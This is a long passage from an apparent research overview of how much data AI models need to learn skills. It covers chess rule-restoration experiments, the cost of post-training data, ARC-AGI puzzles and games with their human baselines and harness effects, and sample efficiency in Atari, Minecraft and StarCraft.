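Marosi and Antal then switched the signal back on and counted the tokens until the model gave legal moves 60% of its probability. From the most advanced checkpoints, this took at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a model of the same size needed from scratch. This count excludes the first 50 steps, which restore the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters. Those steps contain no replies to check, but they are still necessary, and including them raises the share to between 3.1% and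 7.5%.

Even these small percentages amount to many examples. One training step covers about 131,000 tokens, so if 7% of them are replies to check, the model sees about 9,000 examples in a single step. In a separate test, training on only 3,072 replies to checks by a knight raised the probability of legal moves in such positions from 57% to 90%. A knight's check can't be blocked, so these examples included no blocks, and in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal move fell from 39% to 35%. In this single run, the model learned to answer knight checks but did not generalise to blocking.

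### Why the control rule matters

A pretrained network might learn any chess rule faster than a randomly initialized one because it can already read the board. To test this, Marosi and Antal created a control rule by taking the correct replies to check and relabelling every move according to a fixed scrambled list, so that a given move always stood for the same other move. Networks trained from scratch needed the same number of tokens to learn the true and scrambled rules, to within 6%. Pretrained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one.

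Comparison with the control, a scrambled rule, shows that much of the benefit of pretraining is specific to rules that fit what the model has already learned about chess. Pretraining also helps more generally. At the most advanced checkpoint, the smaller models needed about 12 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one, which still implies roughly a tenth or less of what training from scratch would take, leaving out the optimizer steps.

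The cost also fell as the models improved on everything else. To predict it, Marosi and Antal look at a normally trained model that is equally good at the rest of chess, and ask how far its skill in replying to check exceeds the target. They measure this lead in logits, where each logit multiplies the odds of a legal move by about 2.7. One line fitted to 312 runs on chess, web text and a notation for molecules gives

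cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 − 0.97s)

Here s is the lead in logits, and the data requirement is a fraction of the tokens needed to train from scratch. For the chess target of 60%, the formula works out as follows.

| Legal-move probability in a normally trained model at the same stage | Lead over the target | Predicted cost of adding the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 logits | 30% |
| 80% | 1 logit | 3% |
| 92% | 2 logits | 0.3% |

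Individual runs typically differ from the line by a factor of about two. With a separate line for each field, each extra logit of lead reduces the data needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in the molecular notation. This lead predicted the data needed much better than the model's score on the missing skill. Among models that scored near the bottom, the lead correctly ranked 85% of pairs by data needed, while the score correctly ranked 53%, barely better than chance. A low test score is therefore poor evidence that a skill will take a lot of data to add.

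Two experiments with 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. In one, training never rewarded the models for naming the capitals of countries. When this reward was added at the end of training, two such models reached the target with 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch. Three earlier checkpoints of each model did not reach it in the time allowed. In the other experiment, a filter removed 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language. When training resumed on the full text, the model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens needed from scratch, but making up nine tenths took 13%. Counting only Rust text, including what the filter had let through, the model used 13% to 28% as much as an unfiltered model, depending on the level of performance.

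All of these skills belong to a field the model had already trained on extensively. The experiments show how little data a model needs to fill a gap in its knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it needs to learn a skill when its training data contains few related skills.

### Data in post-training

Commercial developers appear to use far more data per skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit them for jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. Developers also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt tasks and a program can check the results. The essay puts the industry's revenue at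 billions of dollars a year.

In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a model tries the same problem repeatedly, and training makes the better attempts more likely. According to the essay, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. These figures are a commentator's estimates, based partly on job advertisements, and developers' own records could differ.

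The attempts are a different kind of data from the experts' work. A developer has to buy a problem and a way of checking it, but the model produces the attempts, so a thousand of them require more compute but no further human effort. Each attempt also provides little information. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts to get one success, and it learns very little from most of the others, while a model that succeeds one time in ten would need only about ten.

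*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues from all this, much as Millidge does, that most progress has come from more and better data. It also cites the fact that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones, arguing that competitors can copy a model's data by distilling the model, but not its training tricks. The four-month gap is suggestive at best, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

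### Poor learners or cheap data

Heavy use of data doesn't prove that models need it. Suppose a developer pays 300 experts $20,000 each to teach a model one skill. That is $6 million, or 0.6 cents per session over a billion sessions. The essay itself notes that a developer can train very inefficiently and still profit because every copy of the model has the skill. A sensible developer keeps buying examples as long as one more is worth more than it costs, and may buy many more than the model needs to perform competently in order to make failures rare.

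If developers have had little reason to economise on data, there should be easy ways to use less of it, and Kotha and Liang found some. Besides mixing web text back in, they tried replacing the usual fine-tuning, which restarts the learning rate, with one continuous schedule that lowers it sharply at the end. For a small model with 4 million tokens of specialised text, this change alone helped as much as having 9.9 times as much computer code, 6.4 times as much mathematics or 2.8 times as many instructions. Moving some of the specialised text to earlier in training helped further with mathematics and instructions. Gains this large from the same text suggest that ordinary fine-tuning wastes a lot of it.

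Robotics is a better test of whether models are poor learners, because the data are expensive and success would be worth a great deal. According to the essay, millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. This is hard to explain by a lack of incentive to use data efficiently. But text teaches a model little about controlling a hand, so a robot's model starts with much less relevant knowledge than a language model learning to format documents. Robotics therefore shows that models need a lot of data when pretraining offers little help, which is compatible with the small amounts that Marosi and Antal measured in chess.

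The amount of data that developers buy doesn't settle how much a trained model needs to learn an office skill. We would need to measure how well a leading model does a job after ten, a hundred and a thousand expert examples of it.

### Whether larger models need fewer examples in reinforcement learning

The evidence on model size is better. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models consistently needed fewer samples to improve at mathematics, but that this advantage grew more slowly as size increased and seemed to be approaching a limit. Reusing the same problems a moderate number of times worked nearly as well as using new ones, so improvement depended mostly on the total amount of training.

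*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learning to use software tools. The largest model improved fastest under all four ways of scoring the models' attempts, and it finished with the best performance. When only complete success was rewarded, the smallest model made hardly any clear progress early on. This may be because small models rarely succeed and so have few successes to learn from.

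In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), by contrast, going from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised a model's starting score in mathematics but added little to its gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased that gain substantially. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a model that starts with a higher score can reach a given score with fewer examples even if it improves no more per example than a model that starts lower.

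Here too the result depends on which data is counted. Adding mathematical text helped models learn more from each reinforcement learning problem, but it increased the total amount of data, and the same could happen between generations of commercial models. These experiments vary model size and training text rather than release date, so they don't tell forecasters how fast the number of examples models need falls each year.

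## Benchmarks that score learning on unfamiliar tasks

Some benchmarks give models unfamiliar tasks and score them on how little experience they need to solve them. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

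### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a program enough practice or enough built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. In simplified form, the definition averages this ratio over many tasks:

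difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 100. The person who needed 10 rounds learned more efficiently, unless that person had already spent years playing similar games.

Nobody can calculate the ratio for a real system, because its full definition depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs for a task, which no general method can find. The ARC tests are therefore designed to hold the denominator constant. Each task is new, so nobody should have practised it. The tasks also draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and symmetries, and that some things pursue goals. Differences in score should then reflect differences in learning, but only if the designers are right about what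 each test-taker already knows.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, also from 2019, is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

A puzzle might show the solver two example pairs, each with an input grid and its solution. In the first pair, the input has three blue rectangular outlines on a black background, one with a gap in its side, and the solution fills the two unbroken outlines with yellow. In the second pair, the outlines are red and irregular, and yellow again fills only the unbroken ones. This rules out "fill the blue shapes" and "fill the rectangles", so the rule must depend on the gap. The solver then gets a grid with five green outlines, two of them broken, and has to colour every cell correctly.

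Scores on ARC puzzles rose slowly at first, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, taking four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training.

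ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but longer chains of rules. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. The winning team, from Nvidia, trained a small model on artificial puzzles, then briefly trained it on each puzzle's own examples before it answered, a method called test-time training. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

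The foundation doubts that these high scores come entirely from learning on the spot. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training data covers the range of possible puzzles so densely that a new one closely resembles something already in it. The foundation believes this happened with both tests, whether or not any developer intended it.

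Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each number stood for. Yet in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were common in its training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

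Nobody tells the player the rules, what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win. In one public game, the player has to discover by trial and error that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

The designers tried to rule out luck and familiarity. They accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so practice on the public games should help less.

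### The human baseline

To find out how many moves people need, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and nobody played the same game twice. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

ARC Prize at first compared an AI's performance on each level with that of the second-best human player. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation changed this in April 2026. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the shortest solution impossible, so the second-best player's action count partly reflected luck. The baseline is now the median number of actions among players who completed the level. The foundation also began giving some credit for beating the baseline, so that one poor level would not ruin the score of an otherwise excellent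 run. Together, these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. Players finished the game in 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 players reached the end. The baseline is also demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

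### Relative human action efficiency

The foundation calls its score relative human action efficiency. For each level that the AI completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI took. The 1.15 limits the credit for beating the baseline. The AI scores zero on any level it fails. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking between them does not lower the score.

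If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and an AI takes 40, the AI scores 25%, which is the square of 20/40. Without the squaring it would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous for such a wasteful solution. An AI that takes three times the baseline scores 11%, and one that takes five times scores 4%. The official test stops a model at five times the baseline to save money.

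Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. An AI that completes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25% for the game. An AI that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The overall score is the average over all games.

A low score can therefore mean different things. An AI would score about 8% if it finished every game with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions, or if it played a twelfth of the games perfectly and understood nothing in the rest.

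### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%. A model that matched the baseline on the tutorial level of every game and then got stuck would have scored several percent, so these models were failing even the tutorials or playing them very inefficiently. The table tracks the record score since then on a set of 55 private games. The standard harness is the same simple software for every model and keeps only the notes that a model writes for itself. A provider's adapter also uses the memory features that the developer built for its model.

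| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and solved five that no AI had solved before.

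ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions Astra took with the number human testers took. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. It kept notes on the games in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take next.

The leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. A middling score for one of these models therefore mostly reflects how many games it understood, and is a poor measure of how efficiently it played. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. This is true of programs that search by brute force, such as the winner of a preview contest in 2025,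 which learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those.

### The December 2026 contest results

The foundation also runs an annual contest, ARC Prize, which requires entrants to publish their code. Entries run without internet access, which excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%.

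Tufa Labs, a research company, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize's (2026) account of the June standings describes an earlier entry from the same team, which used a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem. The model stores the game's state as Python variables, runs code to analyse them, makes a move and checks the result. No one won the $700,000 grand prize for this part of the contest, which requires a score of 100%.

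These results show how quickly capable systems become cheap and open. They are weaker evidence of general learning ability than the scores of commercial models, because the teams built their systems for these particular tests.

### How much the harness matters

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of simple games. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

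OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48%, which would put the model not far behind an ordinary person in July, even though its official score made it seem hardly able to play.

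Astra's results show the same effect on the private games. With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before each move. It scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Perhaps it did better with reasoning off than at the low setting because it did its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, and each run cost less than with the standard harness.

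ARC Prize defended its plain harness in a reply to OpenAI, saying that a standard setup without special features keeps comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reports. It also argues that people can build their own understanding of the games into a harness. The foundation asked researchers to develop harnesses on three public games, then tested them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

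The second argument is a good reason to distrust scores on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several self-reported scores of 99% or more from July 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026) got 95% from GPT-5.6 Sol by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. But they could see these games while building their harness, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger setting and kept the better result.

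The argument is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about any game. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can't do this is at an odd disadvantage in a test of learning. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, though it still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

### What the action count leaves out

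Relative human action efficiency measures only part of Chollet's ratio. Like other measures of learning within a task, it leaves out earlier training, so Astra's score doesn't account for the vast amount of text it learned from. People also bring experience to the test, including from other video games, but they have read far less.

ARC Prize argues that earlier experience shouldn't help much, because the games are new and require only core knowledge. That argument would fail if developers trained their models on many similar games, as the foundation believes they did with similar puzzles. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping most games private and unlike the public ones. It also reserves its official leaderboard for models without special preparation for the test, but it can't enforce that condition because developers rarely disclose their training data.

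The score also doesn't count thinking between moves. Astra needed fewer moves than people, but its best adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Another objection is that the tests favour human perception. The 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* argues that ARC puzzles are better treated as pictures than as strings of symbols. A person sees a closed outline at a glance, while a language model may have to reconstruct it from rows of numbers. The foundation replies that perception is not what holds models back on ARC-AGI-3. It cites the Duke result, in which Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of a game after earlier scoring 0% with the same kind of input.

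That reply is convincing about whether models can read the screen, but it doesn't remove the human bias in the choice of tasks, because the designers picked core knowledge so that people and machines would start from the same assumptions. A machine that lacks some of these assumptions has to learn them from data, and we can't tell from a low score whether it lacked them or was slow to learn the game's rules.

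A stricter test of data efficiency would restrict all of a system's training data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles and no other data. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of data efficiency if we exclude language models and systems that rely on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

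This seems right, and the difference between 44% and 98.5% gives some idea of how much the leading models depend on their other training. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. Vakde's model scored 7%, but the two models faced different puzzles and may have had different amounts of training data, so the scores don't show a fivefold improvement.

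### Whether low scores predicted slow progress

Low early scores on the ARC tests have been poor predictors of how soon AI would do well on them. Language models gained 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 in four years. At that rate, they would have needed another 57 years to reach the 75.7% that o3 scored in December 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. The best score with the adapter reached 99.9%.

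One reason is that the foundation designs each new test around tasks that people find easy and current models find hard. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which announced o3's result, already promised a second test that would be harder for AI. First scores on such a test are bound to be low, whatever the rate of progress.

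The squared penalty can also make steady improvement look sudden. If an AI first needs four times the baseline number of actions, then twice, then the same number, its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%. This probably explains only a small part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3, since the leading models rarely finish games using many more actions than the baseline. The harness explains more of the jump, because the official scores before September understated what models could do with an ordinary memory.

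A low ARC-AGI-3 score did not mean that a model was weak in other fields. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the same month that OpenAI credited it with solving open mathematical problems. A forecaster who treated that score as a measure of general ability would have badly underestimated the model.

The foundation makes a more modest claim about prediction. It says ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while developers only enlarged their models and datasets, then jumped when they introduced models that reason before answering. The jump came shortly before AI coding agents became widely useful. On this view, a jump in scores signals that a new kind of ability has arrived, and the slope of the scores before then means little. The o3 result fits this view well, but it is a single case chosen in hindsight, and OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

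When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. If the first scores are low, they will mainly confirm that the designers found something current models can't do.

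## Games learned from a limited amount of play

Researchers have tracked data efficiency in video games since about 2015, often by comparing programs with people who have had a similar amount of practice. Most of the programs start from random parameters and learn by reinforcement learning. Researchers measure the data in frames or actions of play.

### How fast the required play fell

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published learning curves, which plot a program's score against its amount of play, to find how much play each program needed to reach a fixed score. It then fitted an exponential trend to the lowest amount known at each date.

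| Task | Time for the required play to halve |
|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated robots, with exact positions and speeds as input | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated robots, with pictures as input | 4 to 9 months |

The Atari range means that programs needed 1.6 to 2.3 times less play each year, depending on the target score. The fastest rate, for robots that take pictures as input, comes from tests that began only in 2018. Dorner points out that if one of these trends continued for six and a half years, a simulated figure would learn to walk from a single sample of experience. The trend must therefore end well before then.

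Some of the measured progress came from researchers starting to prioritise data efficiency. When they tuned the existing program Rainbow for scarce data, mainly by training more often on stored play, its data efficiency rose more than tenfold. They previously had little reason to use less data, because one Atari simulator can produce over 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects went from using 200 million frames per game (about 39 days of play) to 90 billion (nearly 48 years). Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in record scores to this extra play.

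Nobody appears to have extended Dorner's series. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) could add a later data point, but most researchers now fix the amount of play and compare scores.

### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of learning from limited play is Atari 100k, in which a program may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 1.85 hours of play per game, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The human scores used for comparison come from professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours.

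Since every game has its own points system, researchers convert the scores to a common scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human testers' average is 1. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scores 1.7 points and the testers averaged 30.5. A program that scores 400.1 points therefore has a normalised score of (400.1 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or about 13.8.

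Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, compare their program with earlier ones. The table gives a selection.

| Program | Year | Mean over 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.945 | 1.090 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 |

### Practising inside a learned model

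EfficientZero V2 gets more out of each frame by learning to predict the game. It has four neural networks. One compresses the screen into a set of numbers called the state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the points gained. The other two suggest promising actions and estimate how many points will follow from a state. The program learns in a loop:

1. It plays some of the real game and stores the screens, actions and points.
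2. Training compares the predicted states and points with what actually happened and corrects the networks.
3. Before each real move, the program picks several possible actions and uses its predictions to follow each one a few steps ahead. It spends more of these simulations on the actions that look best, then chooses one.
4. The results of this search become training targets for the networks that suggest actions and estimate future points, so the next search starts from better guesses.
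5. The program repeats the search on old stored screens with its improved networks, which lets it learn more from the same play.

In Pong, for example, the search might predict that moving the paddle up will lose a point several steps later, even if the program has never lost a point from that position. Early in training, when the predictions are poor, the program estimates future points mainly from the points it actually scored.

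The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, use a learned model of the game for practice rather than for looking ahead. Researchers call the model a world model and the practice imagination. The program starts from a real situation and chooses actions, and the model generates what happens next, including the points. Training then makes the program more likely to choose the actions that worked out well. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that if the model is accurate, the program needs real play only to build it.

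Errors in the model limit how useful imagined play can be, because each predicted screen is the starting point for the next. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) measured these errors in the survival game Craftax-classic. A leading earlier model predicted the whole next screen correctly only 47% of the time, and an improved version did so 51% of the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable because creatures move at random. But in the earlier model's imagined play, creatures also vanished or duplicated, and a program that practises against such creatures may learn tactics that fail in the real game.

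Imagined practice also takes a lot of compute. On a single consumer graphics card, DreamerV3 takes about four hours to learn one Atari game, and DIAMOND, another program with a world model, takes about six days, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

### Why the mean misleads

Human testers beat EfficientZero V2 on 11 of the 26 games, even though its mean human-normalized score was 2.43, more than twice the human level. The program scored zero in Freeway and about 100 points in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the testers averaged 69,571.

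A few easy games pull the mean up. Breakout and Demon Attack contribute more than a third of the program's total normalised score. If every score above the human level counted as 1, the program's average would be about 0.66. The mean can rise while typical performance falls, as happened between EfficientZero and BBF. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, has the subtitle "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency". The median of 0.917 supports that description better than the mean does.

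Human level here also means the level a person reaches after two hours' practice. Dorner cites a median normalised score of 44 for human world records, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a mean of 1,230.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports raising it from 0.84 for BBF to 0.96 by averaging five copies of BBF's network, using about eight times the compute. A single network about as large as the five combined scored 0.72. Kim and colleagues had also found that when text was scarce, averaging several models worked better than enlarging one.

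*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* reports a higher figure, 1.092, and calls it a new record, but its comparison omits EfficientZero V2. The mean of the middle half of EfficientZero V2's per-game averages is between 1.2 and 1.3. The 2026 paper calculates its figure slightly differently, by averaging individual runs, but the results give no sign that its model is ahead. The best result from two hours of play may therefore have improved little since 2024, after rising quickly between 2019 and 2021.

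*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a normalised score of 1.104 using one model for all 26 games. In most earlier work, researchers trained a separate model for each game.

### Minecraft diamonds from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test because each game starts in a new world, and the player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before reaching a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy found one within 100 million steps. *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that a newer method found diamonds within 5 million steps, while DreamerV3 did not.

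*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned without any live play, from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate those actions and to recognise when a player had completed one of 20 tasks, such as obtaining an item. Finally, it practised the tasks in simulations generated by its own predictions, starting from situations in the recordings.

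In 1,000 Minecraft test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An earlier OpenAI program, trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks. Experienced people take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people who could already play, which amounted to more than a year of full-time work, and Hafner and colleagues also gave it the order of the intermediate tasks. It is a large advance in learning from recordings but still far less data-efficient than a person.

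### Thousands of years of StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from far more play. It imitated about 18 years of human games and then played for 13,300 years against versions of itself. These figures come from an essay on the forum LessWrong, to which Byrnes wrote a reply. According to the same essay, a person can become competitive in well under a year.

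AlphaStar's total is about 60 million times the amount of play Atari 100k allows for one game, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. StarCraft is much more complicated than Breakout, and DeepMind may have used far more games than AlphaStar needed to reach the top league, because it could generate more by adding computers. Success on Atari 100k is also no evidence that a program could learn StarCraft in two hours.

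### What people know before they start

A person starting an unfamiliar game already knows a great deal. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They built a simple game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

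| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space filled in to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| As above, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among many similar decoys | 7.7 minutes |
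| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and explored almost at random. The 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, since many people gave up and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep people playing.

Similar changes to a smaller game had little effect on a learning program, because it started with no knowledge of ladders or keys. It learned more slowly only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns similarly.

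The human score on Atari 100k therefore reflects two hours of practice plus a lifetime of learning about objects, and often experience of other games, while the program has only the two hours. The games also suit human knowledge because their designers made them for people. That knowledge can be a handicap elsewhere. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people went straight to a princess they assumed was the goal and missed hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

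Prior knowledge of how things look doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the original pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones, while the learning program needed about 4 million either way. Changing the pictures only reduced the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The players still knew that arrow keys move a character, that things fall and that games have goals, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the gap would be if people knew none of this. The comparison also uses a program from 2018.

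Knowledge of the world is also not enough for good play. *AtariBench* (2026) tested general models that read text and images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 seconds of play. Programs trained specifically for each game came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. The general models had learned from vast amounts of text and pictures, but they hadn't practised these games.

### Does imagined practice count as data?

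EfficientZero V2 trains on two hours of real play and many more hours of predicted play. The LessWrong essay considers this a real gain in data efficiency and argues that the brain probably does something similar.

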